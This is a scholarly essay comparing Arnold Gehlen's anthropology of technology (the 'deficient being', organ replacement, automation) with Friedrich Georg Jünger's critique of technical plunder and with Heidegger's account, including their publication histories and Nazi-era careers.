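# Arnold Gehlen's Account of Technology Compared with Heidegger's and Friedrich Georg Jünger's

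## Three German books on technology and the question they share

Arnold Gehlen, Friedrich Georg Jünger and Martin Heidegger each wrote a general account of technology in the years around and after the Second World War. Gehlen (1904–1976), a philosopher and sociologist, started from the human body, arguing that people need technology because they lack the organs and instincts that fit other animals to an environment. Jünger (1898–1977), a poet, novelist and essayist, described modern technology as a system that uses up nature and subjugates the people who serve it. Heidegger (1889–1976), already famous for *Being and Time* (1927), held that the essence of technology is a way of disclosing the world in which everything appears as stock to be ordered and used. All three found inadequate the everyday view of technology as a set of instruments that people pick up for a purpose and then put away.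 If that view is wrong, it becomes unclear how far human beings could do without technology and how far they control it, and the three accounts share this question.

The German word for their subject, *Technik*, is wider than the English "technology" and covers a pianist's skill as well as a power station. Gehlen (1957), in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* ("The Soul in the Technical Age"), used it at nearly its full breadth, to mean the "capacities and means" with which people make nature serve them by recognising its properties and laws, exploiting them and playing them off against one another. This definition includes both a flint knife and an electronic computer, and Gehlen even adds magic, as "supernatural technique". Jünger mostly meant something more recent. As Marchioni (2017) explains in *Friedrich Georg Jünger, Die Perfektion der Technik*, he contrasted the apparatus and machinery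 of the industrial world (factories, power plants, cars, aircraft) with Aristotle's older idea of the craftsman's tool, and he counted the organisation of human life around the machines as part of Technik. Some of their apparent disagreements arise because Gehlen is generalising about half a million years and Jünger is usually generalising about the time since the steam engine.

### The authors and their texts

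Gehlen rose quickly under the Nazi regime. Klinger's *Zucht und Leistung* (1997), a hostile but closely documented study, records that Gehlen joined the party on 1 May 1933, aged twenty-nine, and by the end of 1934 held the Leipzig chair of his teacher Hans Driesch, whom the authorities had removed. He then held posts in Königsberg and Vienna. After the war he went through denazification, taught in Speyer and Aachen, and became a sharp conservative critic of the protest movements of the late 1960s.

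Gehlen's main work, *Der Mensch* ("Man", 1940), contains the theory on which his later account of technology rests, that the human being is a deficient being (*Mängelwesen*), an animal without specialised organs or reliable instincts. Klinger reads the theory as a justification of the Führer state, on the grounds that a creature not guided by instinct needs leadership and discipline. The 1940 text does end by calling man the being of *Zucht*, a word that means both discipline and breeding. The German army's psychologists also took an interest in the book, and in 1942 one of their offices told the philosopher Josef Pieper, who was serving there, to prepare a talk on it for an inspection. This history is a good reason to be wary of what Gehlen says about authority. But one can accept that people need tools without accepting that they need a Führer, so the history does not settle whether he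 was right about tools.

Gehlen wrote a short book on industrial society in 1949, *Sozialpsychologische Probleme in der industriellen Gesellschaft*, and expanded it in 1957 into *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter*. Morat (2009), in *Der lange Schatten der Kulturkritik*, counts fifteen editions and 106,000 copies sold by the year of Gehlen's death, more than for any of his other books. Morat attributes this partly to the more resonant title and to the series, Rowohlt's "German encyclopedia", which was one of the most influential paperback lists of the 1950s and sold for 1.90 marks a volume.

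Jünger's book reached its readers with more difficulty. He came out of the First World War a nationalist and spent the 1920s as a political journalist and activist, but drew away from the National Socialists early in the 1930s. In *Interview on F. G. Jünger*, Crew places him among the conservatives in "inner emigration", dissidents who stayed in Germany through the dictatorship. West Germany awarded him its Order of Merit in 1963.

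Jünger wrote the essay in the spring and summer of 1939, and from 1940 it circulated among friends of the Jünger brothers under the title *Illusionen der Technik*. According to Marchioni, the Hamburg publisher Benno Ziegler agreed to publish it, but a British air raid destroyed the first printed copies in 1942. Jünger revised the text, and the Frankfurt publisher Vittorio Klostermann took it over in 1943 and had 3,000 copies printed. Nearly all of them burned in the raid on Freiburg on 27 November 1944. *Die Perfektion der Technik* finally appeared in March 1946, and Jünger revised and greatly enlarged it for the fourth edition of 1953. By *Perfektion* he meant completion, the state in which technology has become a seamless system, and he did not imply that this was good. The 1949 English translation was titled *The Failure of Technology*, which conveys his verdict but not the idea of completion.

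Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933 and became rector of Freiburg University that year. He resigned as rector in 1934, which Klinger attributes partly to disappointed ambition and warns against mistaking for resistance. After the war he lost the right to teach for several years, and he presented his philosophical work under the Nazis as criticism of the regime. Kellerer notes that he mainly cited a lecture on the modern world picture, which he gave on 9 June 1938 but did not publish until 1950.

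Heidegger first presented his account of technology to a club in Bremen, where he gave four lectures on 1 December 1949 under the common title "Insight into That Which Is". The second was "Das Gestell", usually translated "Enframing", his name for the essence of modern technology. He repeated the lectures at Bühlerhöhe, near Baden-Baden, in March 1950. According to Monoskop's *Martin Heidegger*, an online bibliography, he delivered an expanded version of the second lecture in Munich on 18 November 1953, in a series on the arts in the technological age. He published that version, "The Question Concerning Technology", twice in 1954, in the yearbook of the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts and in his own collection *Vorträge und Aufsätze*, and again in 1962 in a small volume with the fourth Bremen lecture, "The Turning".

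### Older views

German writers had been arguing about the machine since the Romantics. Ernst Kapp, whose 1877 book was the first with "philosophy of technology" in its title, held that people unconsciously project their organs into their tools, so that a hammer resembles a fist and a hook resembles a bent finger. Gehlen would instead start from the organs people lack.

Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*, saw technology as conquest. In Marchioni's summary, Spengler's man strikes a Faustian bargain to dominate nature, becomes the slave of what he has made, and finally perishes with his machines. Marchioni counts Spengler and Ludwig Klages among Jünger's direct forerunners. Klages told a youth gathering in October 1913 that "civilisation" was an orgy of devastation under which the earth was withering. Gehlen, by contrast, remarked in 1957 that people already found one-dimensional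 derivations of history like Hegel's or Spengler's outdated, and that there was something poetic about them.

The third position belongs to Friedrich Georg's elder brother Ernst Jünger, a decorated soldier who had become famous for his descriptions of the trenches. In *Die totale Mobilmachung* (1930) and *Der Arbeiter* ("The Worker", 1932), he used the term "total mobilisation" for the process by which a society turns everything in it into usable energy. *An Indication of Being* (Blok 2011) gives examples. Under fire, a church becomes a landmark for the artillery or a lookout, rather than a house of God. By the end of the war, even a woman at a sewing machine at home was doing work that was at least indirectly useful at the front. Ernst Jünger did not want to return to the world before this mobilisation. He thought that a new human type, the worker, was at home in the mobilised world, and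 that one should affirm that world and so arrive at a new order.

Friedrich Georg Jünger had once held a similar view, that technology is neutral and people can use it as they like. He had given this up by 1939, and the first title of his essay, "Illusions of Technology", fits an author who had shared some of those illusions. Marchioni calls the essay a kind of photographic negative of *Der Arbeiter*, with the same total system but with the worker as its victim.

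### Who read whom

Heidegger read Friedrich Georg Jünger before he gave any of his lectures on technology, and more than seven years before the Bremen lectures. Crew dates the reading to May 1942 and reports that Heidegger judged the book "outstanding". No edition was on sale yet, so he must have read a manuscript or proofs. Yamamoto, in the Japanese study *On F. G. Jünger's Relation to Heidegger's Critique of Technology*, adds that the two men met that year through preparations for the book, and that both Jünger brothers later wrote for the volume honouring Heidegger's sixtieth birthday in 1949.

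It is harder to say how much Heidegger took from Jünger's essay. Crew calls the essay crucial to the development of Heidegger's philosophy of technology. Yamamoto finds close parallels between the two men but thinks who came first matters less than that both saw the same problem.

Yamamoto quotes Jünger from the seventh edition, published in 1993, after the major enlargement of 1953. A sentence in that edition may date from 1939, from the 1943 revision, or from after Heidegger spoke in Bremen. To prove borrowing from a particular phrase, one would have to show that it was in the 1942 version.

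The other is Ernst, the elder brother, to whom Heidegger acknowledged a debt in print. He wrote that "The Question Concerning Technology" owed an "enduring stimulus" to the descriptions in *Der Arbeiter*. Blok shows from the notes published in the collected works that Heidegger had worked through Ernst Jünger's books during the 1930s, well before he saw the younger brother's manuscript, and had concluded that Ernst never got beyond Nietzsche's will to power. After the war, Ernst Jünger's contribution to the birthday volume of 1949 asked whether one could cross the line out of nihilism, and in 1955 Heidegger answered, for Ernst's own sixtieth birthday, that one should first ask about the line. Blok also reports Michael Zimmerman's view that the influence was partly political, because Ernst Jünger helped to convince Heidegger that only a radical new beginning, such as National Socialism promised,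 could save Germany from the future he forecast. Since the brothers shared so much material, a motif common to Friedrich Georg Jünger and Heidegger could easily have reached both of them from *Der Arbeiter*. Heidegger did read Friedrich Georg's manuscript in 1942, and the two were friends, but the "crucial" influence remains a plausible guess.

The evidence linking Gehlen to the other two is weaker still. He cites the philosopher Max Scheler, the economist Werner Sombart, Paul Alsberg and José Ortega y Gasset when he derives technology from the human lack of organs. On automation he relies on the engineer Hermann Schmidt and on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He calls it "primitive and provincial" to attack the spirit of science or technology as if it consisted of mechanical models of thought. This criticism could apply to Jünger, who emphasizes mechanism, but Gehlen doesn't say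 whom he means.

The contents list of Gehlen's collected works at the Universität Regensburg includes two essays from 1953, "Man and Technology" and "Technology as Anthropology Sees It", and one from 1954, "The Prejudice against Technology". The title and date of the 1954 essay are not enough to show that it answers Jünger's enlarged edition or Heidegger's Munich lecture, both from 1953. One can still compare the three writers' arguments and see which hold up, without treating Gehlen's as replies to the other two.

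### Three meanings of "necessary"

All three writers hold that technology is in some sense necessary. But "necessary" can mean at least three different things, which are easy to confuse.

It can be a claim about human nature, that human beings never could live without tools. This is what Gehlen means when he says that Technik, in the most general sense, belongs to the essence of man. The evidence would have to come from biology and prehistory, and the claim does not concern any particular machine. It would be true of a band of hunters with fire, spears and flint knives. Gehlen mentions that the old high cultures of South America ran complicated states without ever inventing the wheel, and so had no carts or potter's wheels.

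To call technology necessary can also mean that the people alive today could not survive without industry. Gehlen means this when he calls technology, in its partnership with industrial production, the precondition of mankind's continued existence. He argues that as long as wood was the main material and tamed animals were a main source of power, the slow yearly growth of plants and herds limited material culture and, in the last resort, the number of people. Coal and oil lifted that limit, and industry now keeps alive a population that could not have grown so large without it. This necessity therefore has a historical beginning, and a person can admit it and still deplore it. Jünger does roughly that. Marchioni devotes a whole chapter to Jünger's argument that people have become dependent on the entire technical apparatus, a dependence that Jünger plainly does not offer as a point in the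 apparatus's favour.

Finally, it can be the claim that technology takes its course and nobody can direct it. Gehlen quotes the industrialist and politician Walther Rathenau, who wrote that mechanisation grew up unintended and even unnoticed, like a process of nature, rather than from any free and conscious agreement. Marchioni sees people's control over technology as the central issue in Jünger's book. To sharpen the issue, he cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who remarked that it is no use declaring that we should use technology for good ends until we know whether we are free to use it for any ends at all.

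Rathenau's sentence, however, concerns only how mechanisation began, and something that began without a plan can still be regulated. Nobody planned the growth of road traffic, but legislatures impose speed limits. To show that technology escapes control, one would need a further argument, for instance that each attempt to regulate the machinery only produces more machinery. One can also take a dark view of technology without believing that it escapes control. Crew stresses that Jünger and Heidegger both broke with Spengler by refusing fatalism. Heidegger meant his term *Geschick*, "destining", to name a historical sending that people did not choose but need not blindly obey.

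The three claims are independent of one another. Even if people have always needed tools, they may not need nuclear power stations. Even if eight billion people depend on industry, a parliament may still be able to decide which industries to keep. And if nobody could steer technology, it would not follow that human beings had needed it from the start.

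## Gehlen's argument that human beings need technology

Gehlen argues more directly for the claim about human nature than for the other two claims about necessity. In a few pages near the start of *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter*, he argues that human beings lack specialised organs and instincts, so they fit no natural environment the way a mole fits the soil. They can therefore survive only by intelligently altering whatever conditions they find. Since Technik consists of the capacities and means for doing this, Gehlen concludes that it belongs to the essence of man.

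Gehlen credits the biological premises to anthropology since Scheler, and the inference from them to Sombart, Alsberg and Ortega, but he disagrees with Scheler about the mind. In *Der Mensch*, Gehlen (1955) quotes with approval Scheler's example of a dog that may live in a garden for years and visit every corner, but never forms a picture of the whole garden that is independent of its own body's position. Scheler explained the human ability to form such a picture by a separate principle, spirit (*Geist*). Gehlen thinks instead that it grows out of the way human beings move, touch, see and stand upright. This lets him start from the body alone, without assuming a mind outside nature. He admits that the human intellect remains a riddle, but thinks we can at least see its use to a creature with such a body, since it lets people adapt the conditions to their bodies instead of having to adapt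 their bodies to the conditions, as animals do.

### The deficient being

Gehlen gives the biological basis for his argument in *Der Mensch*, and Ebnother (2025), in *Arnold Gehlen*, quotes its list of human deficiencies at length. Humans have no natural protection against bad weather, no natural weapons, and no body built for running away. Most animals have sharper senses. Human children need care for an unusually long time, and Gehlen says humans have a dangerous lack of true instincts. "Under natural conditions, among dangerous predators," he concludes, "man would long ago have died out."

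Gehlen also calls the human being embryonic, a term Nielsen (2023) explains in *Tendenz auf mehr Leben*. The Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann described human birth as a kind of premature birth that has become normal for the species. Gehlen held that humans remain for life at a bodily stage that other primates pass through in the womb, before they specialise. Nielsen grants that critics from the natural and human sciences have attacked this account of human anatomy.

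The idea is very old. In Plato's *Protagoras*, as retold by Rosales Rodríguez in *Técnica y naturaleza humana según Arnold Gehlen* (1999), Epimetheus gives strength, speed and natural weapons to the animals and has nothing left for human beings, so Prometheus steals fire and the knowledge of crafts for them. Johann Gottfried Herder, in an essay on the origin of language from around 1771, wrote of human "gaps and shortcomings" and called the newborn the most orphaned child of nature. Gehlen names Herder as his forerunner, although Ebnother points out that the word *Mängelwesen* ("deficient being") does not occur in that essay. According to *Man as a deficient being*, an entry by the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, Gehlen was the first to put the idea at the centre of a theory of man.

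### Replacing, strengthening and relieving organs

Gehlen distinguishes three kinds of technique by what they do for the body. Some replace an organ that people lack, as weapons do. Others strengthen an organ that people already have. A stone in the hand hits far harder than a bare fist, and the microscope and the telephone also multiply natural abilities. A third kind relieves an organ or takes it out of use, and in the end saves labour of any sort. His example is the wheeled cart, which removes the need to drag loads.

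Gehlen says that a passenger in an aeroplane has all three at once. The machine replaces the wings that people never grew, far outdoes anything an animal can do in the air, and carries the passenger over enormous distances without effort.

The example is neat, but it also shows how loosely Gehlen uses the idea of a lack. People have survived without wings, as horses have. Having no fur is a lack if people would freeze to death without it, but having no wings is a lack only by comparison with birds, or for someone who wants to fly. According to Rosales Rodríguez, the philosopher Friedrich Rapp makes a similar point about supersonic aircraft, nuclear reactors and colour television. They all spare people some effort, but nobody built them to escape a threat to life. Once survival is secure, something in the culture has to make people feel that their situation needs changing.

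Gehlen counts fire as a replacement for a missing organ if people first used it for safety or warmth. If they first used it for cooking, it relieved the teeth and the gut instead. His scheme therefore classifies uses rather than objects, and it leaves out some uses, such as smelting copper, a task that no human organ performs.

The hammer is a clear case of strengthening, which makes it an awkward example for a theory of deficiency. According to Rosales Rodríguez, the sociologist Heinrich Popitz objected that tools that strengthen the hand exploit an aptitude rather than make up for a defect. Gehlen could accept much of this, since he himself remarked, in a line Nielsen quotes, that the brain and hands together make all specialised organs superfluous. But in that case people owe their tools as much to their bodies' abilities as to their deficiencies.

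The wheel interests Gehlen mainly because nature offers no model for it. He says the same of the bow and arrow, of making fire by drilling wood against wood, and of the flint knife, whose guided cutting edge he thinks has no natural counterpart. The knife is a doubtful example, since beavers cut wood with their teeth. Gehlen takes these inventions as evidence that people create techniques and don't just imitate nature. But the South American high cultures did without the wheel, so he can claim that human beings need tools of some kind, but not that they needed the wheel.

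The example of the wheel also distinguishes Gehlen's view from Kapp's theory of organ projection. Guchet (2023), in *Technologies d'organes et extension theories*, reports the objection that many artefacts resemble no organ, but adds that Kapp was thinking more of operations than of shapes. Gehlen's theory requires neither kind of resemblance, only that a tool do a job the body does badly or not at all. Scholars disagree about how close the two theories are. Thies, in *So viel Seele war nie*, credits Kapp with a similar theory of compensation. Maye and Scholz reject that reading, arguing that Kapp was asking how people come to know themselves through technology. Liggieri and Tamborini (2021), in *Organismus und Technik*, read Kapp in much the same way, and they seem to be right on this point, since one can learn about the arm from a lever without believing that the arm is deficient.

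### From grown things to lifeless ones

Gehlen then describes a trend that runs through the whole history of culture. People first used technology to replace human organs, and eventually to replace the organic in general, meaning things that grow, such as timber, hides and oxen.

The change is easy to see in materials. Medieval builders still made most of their ships, bridges and carts from wood, and people heated only with wood. Since then concrete, metals, coal and coke have largely displaced it. Steel cable has replaced leather and hemp, gas and electric light have replaced wax candles, aniline dyes have replaced indigo and purple, and synthetic drugs have replaced nearly all medicinal herbs. Gehlen mentions that people were already expecting plastic car bodies. Following the sociologist Hans Freyer, he says that the final aim is a material with whatever properties one wishes. A chemist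 sets out to make a substance that can be shaped at first and then hardens by itself, or one that stays pliable at every temperature.

The same thing happened with power. Steam engines and combustion engines replaced muscle and made the culture dependent on coal and oil. Gehlen concedes that these fuels are the remains of long-dead organisms, but their supply doesn't depend on what grows each year. With hydroelectric and nuclear power, people stopped depending on organic matter for energy.

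Gehlen explains why history runs in this direction with an idea from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that the intellect exists for action, and above all for making things. It therefore grasps what is solid and lifeless but misses what is fluid and living. Gehlen thinks the sciences confirm this. He says that mathematical models fit inorganic nature with astonishing accuracy, but that we know hardly more about what life is than the first Greek philosophers did, despite all the progress of organic chemistry.

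This was already a bold claim in 1957, four years after the discovery of the structure of DNA, and it looks much weaker now. Liggieri and Tamborini list gene editing and biorobotics among the technologies that now blur the line between organism and machine. A follower of Bergson could reply that gene editors succeed because they treat the cell as chemistry, and so as lifeless matter. Even if this reply rescues the explanation, the trend remains doubtful, since biologists who understand cells in this way can go back to growing things, for instance when they get bacteria to produce a drug. In a later text that Rosales Rodríguez quotes, Gehlen himself calls animal breeding a genuine and very old technique of the organic.

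Gehlen's argument also has a more practical difficulty. People who burn coal escape the limit set by what grows each year by using up a stock that does not grow back on any human timescale. Jünger called living off such a stock plunder. Heinrich Stork, another critic whom Rosales Rodríguez cites, found it naive of Gehlen to write as if an unlimited human will to mastery had unlimited resources to draw on.

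### From needing tools to needing industry

At the opening of his second chapter (p. 23), Gehlen goes much further and claims that mankind can no longer exist without industry. He makes this claim in a relative clause, as if it were settled, while introducing a different subject, the effect of industrial culture on mental life.

Humans' physical deficiency cannot explain why industry arose, because the deficiency is much older. By Gehlen's own dating, people have been making flint knives for about half a million years, and for nearly all of that time they lived without industry, in bodies he thinks were as badly equipped as ours. Gehlen himself traces industry to the combination of analytical natural science, the first engines and the spirit of rational capitalism. Rapp asked why technical development did not proceed evenly everywhere if relief was its common root. The answer has to lie in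 historical causes like those Gehlen names rather than in human anatomy.

The argument that coal and oil lifted the limit on population does support the claim on page 23. It's a good argument, and it needs no premise about claws or instincts. An animal with thick fur and natural weapons would depend on coal just as much as we do if coal had allowed its population to grow.

Gehlen's theory of human nature supports the more modest claim that a creature living by altering its conditions can come to depend on the altered ones. Industry may therefore have created a new need while relieving an old one. The philosopher Karl Jaspers saw this dependence as a danger. In a passage that Rosales Rodríguez contrasts with Gehlen, Jaspers wrote that technology makes life depend on an artificial apparatus, and that if the apparatus fails, comfort turns into a distress that nobody had known before.

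Gehlen also offers a motive for technology. He writes that man must strive to extend his power over nature because this is the law of his life, and that for tens of thousands of years the imaginary power of magic was enough to satisfy him. But magic cannot provide food or shelter, so if it satisfied this striving, the striving differs from the need for those things.

### Objections from biology

Gehlen opens the book with the thesis that there is no human being without technology and no technology without human beings. Thies objects that apes make tools too, which makes the second half of the thesis false. The first half can stand, because it is about dependence. A chimpanzee that loses its twig for catching termites can eat fruit, whereas human beings without fire, clothing, shelter or weapons would soon die in most climates. Thies adds that humans have other special gifts, such as cooperation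 with a division of labour. Plato makes a similar point in his myth, in which people who had fire and crafts remained the prey of animals until Zeus sent them shame and justice so that they could live together. Gehlen can accept this, since he lists systems of cooperation among the things that no human society lacks, but it means that tools are only one of several things people cannot do without.

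A harder problem is how human beings lived long enough to invent tools if they would have died out without them. Popitz asked how Gehlen, or anyone else, could know when a creature is fit to survive. Our ancestors evidently were fit to survive with the crudest techniques, or with none. Perhaps, then, human organs became weak because people used tools, rather than the other way round. Guchet describes a family of theories in which human beings both produce their techniques and are produced by them. As devices took over the work of muscles, and later some of the work of the mind, they helped to shape the people who used them. For example, once people cut with stone blades, a child born with smaller teeth was no worse off.

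Gehlen has a reply, which Ebnother takes from the revised edition of *Der Mensch* of 1950. "Deficient being" expresses a comparison with animals, he says there, and does not state what man is in himself. He prefers to define man as the acting being. He also denies that there were ever any "natural men", by which he means people without weapons, fire, prepared food and shelter. So he is not telling a story about a helpless creature whom tools came along and rescued. This answers the objection, at a price. If weak bodies and good tools developed together, deficiency cannot be what explains why technology began. What remains is that all human societies live by tools and could not live otherwise. That is a smaller claim, but it is enough for the conclusion that technology belongs to human nature. (Heidegger would object to defining human beings by a comparison with animals in the first place.)

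Nielsen thinks Gehlen's deeper insight is that humans have a surplus of drive, and she doubts that deficiency is central to his theory. Because no instinct determines what human drives should aim at, people have more drive than any fixed task can use up. A baby babbles, pulls faces and grabs whatever comes near without wanting anything in particular, and its needs take on a definite shape only through this activity.

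In Gehlen's system, lack and surplus are two sides of the same thing, but they support different conclusions. If human beings are deficient, they would die without technology, whereas if they have surplus drive, they will go on inventing long after they are safe. Deficiency explains, at best, technologies such as fire and the spear. Surplus drive better explains most of what we now call technology, including the aeroplane, the telephone and the microscope.

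### Tools that are good for nothing else

Gehlen opens his book by remarking that even the crudest flint hand-axe had the ambiguity of atomic energy, since it was both a useful tool and a deadly weapon. Thies takes him to mean that technology is morally neutral because people can use any technology for good or ill. Thies reports Günther Anders's objection that some technologies, such as the hydrogen bomb, cannot serve any noble purpose. Thies adds that devices favour some uses over others and do not change to suit whatever the user wants.

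One can defend Gehlen by distinguishing the knowledge from the device. Physicists who understand nuclear fusion can try to build a power station with it, so the knowledge, like the hand-axe, can be used for good or harm. Unlike a hand-axe, the bomb is designed to destroy cities, and the best that anyone can do with it is to threaten. Supporters of deterrence think that this threat keeps the peace, but even they hope that nobody will ever set the bomb off. Anders is therefore right about the device, and not all tools are neutral. But Gehlen's argument about need doesn't depend on their neutrality, because people can need tools in general even if some tools are good only for harm.

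### Relief and the conservative conclusion

Gehlen thinks that words, habits and rituals bring relief, as carts and aeroplanes do. Naming a thing is already a way of dealing with it, one that takes the least possible effort and changes nothing in the world. Habits and rituals spare people from having to decide afresh each time. From the 1950 edition of *Der Mensch* onwards, he gives this role above all to institutions, among which Ebnother lists marriage, the family, churches, the army, the courts and the state.

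Ebnother finds this an unusual argument for conservatism. Conservatives generally start from a fixed human nature and defend the order that suits it, whereas Gehlen starts from a being that has no fixed nature and so depends on the order it has built. But his reasoning has the same gap as the argument about industry. People may well need some institutions, but this does not justify any particular marriage law. Other sociologists developed the same anthropology differently. Ebnother mentions Dieter Claessens, who put relations between people at its centre.

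Rosales Rodríguez also worries that if technology exists to relieve people of burdens, it might relieve them of arguing about how they want to live. Societies would then accept efficiency and productivity as final standards and leave the rest to a process that supposedly corrects itself. Rosales Rodríguez calls this a "normative" form of technological determinism and thinks Gehlen's ideas lend themselves to it.

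Gehlen is less of a determinist than this suggests. He denies that any single invention can be derived from human nature, and in the last pages of the 1957 book he admires only people who pursue the mind's more demanding aims within the apparatus instead of keeping their distance from it. Still, anyone who believes that the law of human life requires people to extend their power over nature will have little advice for a parliament that wants to limit that power.

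## Machines that run by themselves: Gehlen against Jünger

Gehlen thinks a human striving for power only partly explains technology. He adds a second motive, a fascination with automatism, meaning any process that runs and repeats by itself, whether in a body, a ritual, the heavens or a machine. Jünger also thought that self-running processes distinguish modern technology from that of all other ages. Both accounts use the word *Vollendung* ("completion") for the end of this development. Gehlen quotes the engineer Hermann Schmidt, for whom technology reaches its methodical completion in automation. In the 1946 text that Marchioni quotes, Jünger writes that only automatism brings technology to the completion we are beginning to see in it. Gehlen sees automation as the latest step in a long history of relief, while Jünger thinks it uses up the earth's resources and takes away people's independence.

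### The action circle and the need for regularity

Gehlen's explanation starts with someone hammering in a nail, who sees that it leans and adjusts the aim of the next blow. Gehlen calls this loop between thing, hand and eye the action circle (*Handlungskreis*). A person plans a movement, feels whether it has worked, corrects it, and after enough repetition does it out of habit. Schmidt held that all meaningful human behaviour has this form. Gehlen agrees, and includes speech because people hear themselves talk. He also cites Norbert Wiener's idea of feedback, in which the result of one action influences the next.

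Heartbeat, breathing, walking and habitual movements are all small automatisms. Gehlen infers that people respond to similar processes outside themselves, such as the stars returning to their places or an animal keeping stubbornly to its habits, as if to something of their own kind. He calls this resonance, and it rests on his view that people cannot know themselves directly and have to compare themselves with something that isn't human, then mark the difference. This is why they have taken the soul for a shadow or a reflection and traced their descent from animals.

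This also explains how magic could satisfy people for so long even though it did not work. According to Gehlen, magicians wanted above all to keep nature to its usual course. They summoned rain or wind that had failed to come, warded off eclipses and deformed births, which they saw as bad omens, and performed rites to help the crops on the exact dates for tilling, sowing and harvest. They believed that the right formula would work by itself if it was repeated exactly. Magic was a technique for a world that people imagined as an automaton with a soul, and it relieved them of a feeling of helplessness. Gehlen sees a remnant of this belief in the businessmen and politicians who consult astrologers. In his view, the old fascination with things that run by themselves was fully satisfied only recently, by clocks, engines and rotating machines.

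Gehlen's evidence for this is thin. He mentions young people's fascination with cars, but they may love cars because cars are fast. He also says that the inventors of perpetual motion machines never expected any practical benefit, but some plainly did, since they designed wheels to grind corn for ever at no cost. Resonance may well add to the pleasure of watching an engine run, but it is much harder to show that resonance drove the development of engines. Mine owners had a practical reason to pay for engines, because they needed water pumped out of their shafts.

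### From the hand tool to the thermostat

Schmidt's account of the stages of technology, which Gehlen adopts, does not depend on this psychology. With a tool, the worker supplies the physical force and the mental effort. A powered machine takes over the force. An automaton takes over the mental effort as well, so people need only set the purpose. In sawing, for instance, the stages would be a handsaw, a powered saw that someone guides, and an unattended sawmill.

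Gehlen notices that technical development moves inwards. People first hand over to technology the work of single organs, then muscular force in general, and finally the action circle itself, including its checking and correcting. He adds that electronic computers already solve differential equations faster and better than people do.

To explain the last stage, Gehlen distinguishes steering from regulation. A driver steers a car by giving it commands from outside, whereas a regulated system changes what it does in response to its own results. In a hot-water tank, a thermometer registers the temperature and switches the heating current on or off, using only a very small part of the energy flowing through the system. Gehlen thought it technically conceivable that a car could regulate itself in this way and relieve the driver, and engineers have since built such cars.

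The body regulates blood pressure by a similar loop. When the pressure rises, nerves in the wall of the aorta send signals to a centre in the medulla oblongata, where the brain joins the spinal cord. This centre relaxes the walls of the outlying blood vessels. They widen, more blood flows out of the aorta, and the pressure there falls. The fall sets off the reverse process, so the pressure swings around a mean value. Breathing, blood sugar and body temperature work in much the same way.

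Gehlen then warns against making too much of this comparison. He calls the relation between the water heater and the blood vessels isomorphism, meaning that they share a form, but the elements that make up that form are fundamentally different. Nobody who builds a thermostat has come closer to making life, he says, and there is no technical copy of cell division.

This is a sensible warning, and it also weakens Gehlen's theory of motives. He reports that engineers developed their regulators before anyone noticed the likeness to living bodies, and concludes that they had been modelling life unconsciously, from a kind of instinct. A simpler explanation is that engineers arrived at the same solution as evolution because the problem was the same. Measuring a quantity and correcting it is a good way to hold it steady against unpredictable disturbances.

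### Hunger and plunder

In a passage of his book excerpted in English as *The machine organization gives nothing* (2022), Jünger contrasts factories with vineyards and orchards, whose abundance cheers people even when it earns them nothing. A cotton mill or a foundry always gives him the impression of devouring something. He argues that technology only brings existing riches to us, processes them and uses them up, although most people believe it creates them.

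In the English passage quoted in *FG Jünger on Forms of Wealth and Technical Impoverishment* (2021), Jünger distinguishes riches that a person *is* from riches that a person *has*. The first kind is a regal quality that gives lavishly, like the Nile, and no mere consumer can create it. This may describe a generous character well, but Jünger needs an argument about material goods to show that factories leave people with fewer shoes.

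Jünger argues that even the smallest mechanical process consumes more energy than it produces, so all of them together cannot create abundance. This is a mistake. A pump uses more energy than it puts into the water it lifts, but the people of a dry village are still better off with it. Jünger's vineyard also takes in far more energy from the sun than ends up in the grapes.

Jünger has a much better argument about stocks of natural resources. He argues that in a healthy economy people preserve the substance they work with, whereas oil, coal and ore companies use theirs up, however rational their methods of drilling and mining. He calls this *Raubbau* (plunder), extraction that uses up its source without restoring it. He applies the term to farming too. Artificial fertiliser, he says, is a technical advance because it forces uninterrupted crops from overburdened land, but people could no longer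 feed themselves without it. He takes nature reserves as a sign of the same process, since nobody would have to fence off land if people were not destroying the rest.

Jünger thought that perfecting technology, in his sense of completing it, would increase the plunder of resources rather than reduce waste. A machine that trebles its predecessor's output has a more rational design, and he says that it consumes more for that very reason. Technicians rationalise the process inside the factory and neglect the resources it draws on, so each improvement speeds up the extraction. As resources run down, people have to rationalise again, and they extract what is left even more efficiently. In a passage near the end of the book, quoted by Yamamoto, Jünger concludes that a completed technology would plunder the whole planet by the most rational methods possible. It would also require more of people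 than they have to give, and leave them exhausted and apathetic.

Jünger did not expect the profit motive to stop this. A review in The European Conservative quotes his remark that the technician will ruin even a profitable enterprise if it refuses to rationalise. Yamamoto connects the plunder with capitalism, but Jünger also criticises socialists, remarking that they are indignant about the exploitation of factory workers only while in opposition.

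The weak step in Jünger's argument is his claim that a better machine must consume more. A better machine may need less material for each item, and total consumption then rises only if people buy enough extra items to outweigh the saving. Sometimes they do. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Jünger therefore describes a real tendency, but it doesn't hold in every case.

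Jünger's own example of whaling shows how people can resist the process he describes. As Marchioni explains, Jünger held that organisation is a sign of scarcity, because people organise the hunt ever more elaborately as the whales dwindle, until nothing is left to distribute. In 1982, however, governments agreed to stop commercial whaling, and this form of organisation has since restored the stocks of some species, including humpback whales.

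### Dead time and interchangeable work

Jünger also denies that machines save work, because he looks at the technical organisation as a whole. He argues that every machine takes a great deal of labour to produce, and that where it replaces manual work, it creates additional work elsewhere for the people who supply and maintain it.

Free time is also not the same as leisure. Citkowska-Kimla (2017) explains in *Pionierskość i aktualność przemyśleń Friedricha Georga Jüngera z Perfekcji techniki* that Jünger understood true leisure as unlimited, undivided time for intellectual or artistic activity. He thought many people were incapable of it and would try to kill any free time they gained. He found mechanical habits even in their pleasures. Sportsmen trained by tables and records, and visitors to the Munich Oktoberfest rode mechanical swings to mechanical music.

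Jünger blamed the clock for much of this. He contrasted living time, in which no moment is like another, with the "dead time" of clocks, in which each second repeats the one before and passes without regard to anyone's life. He argued that automata and exact science would be impossible without clocks, since both require people to measure and repeat a process precisely.

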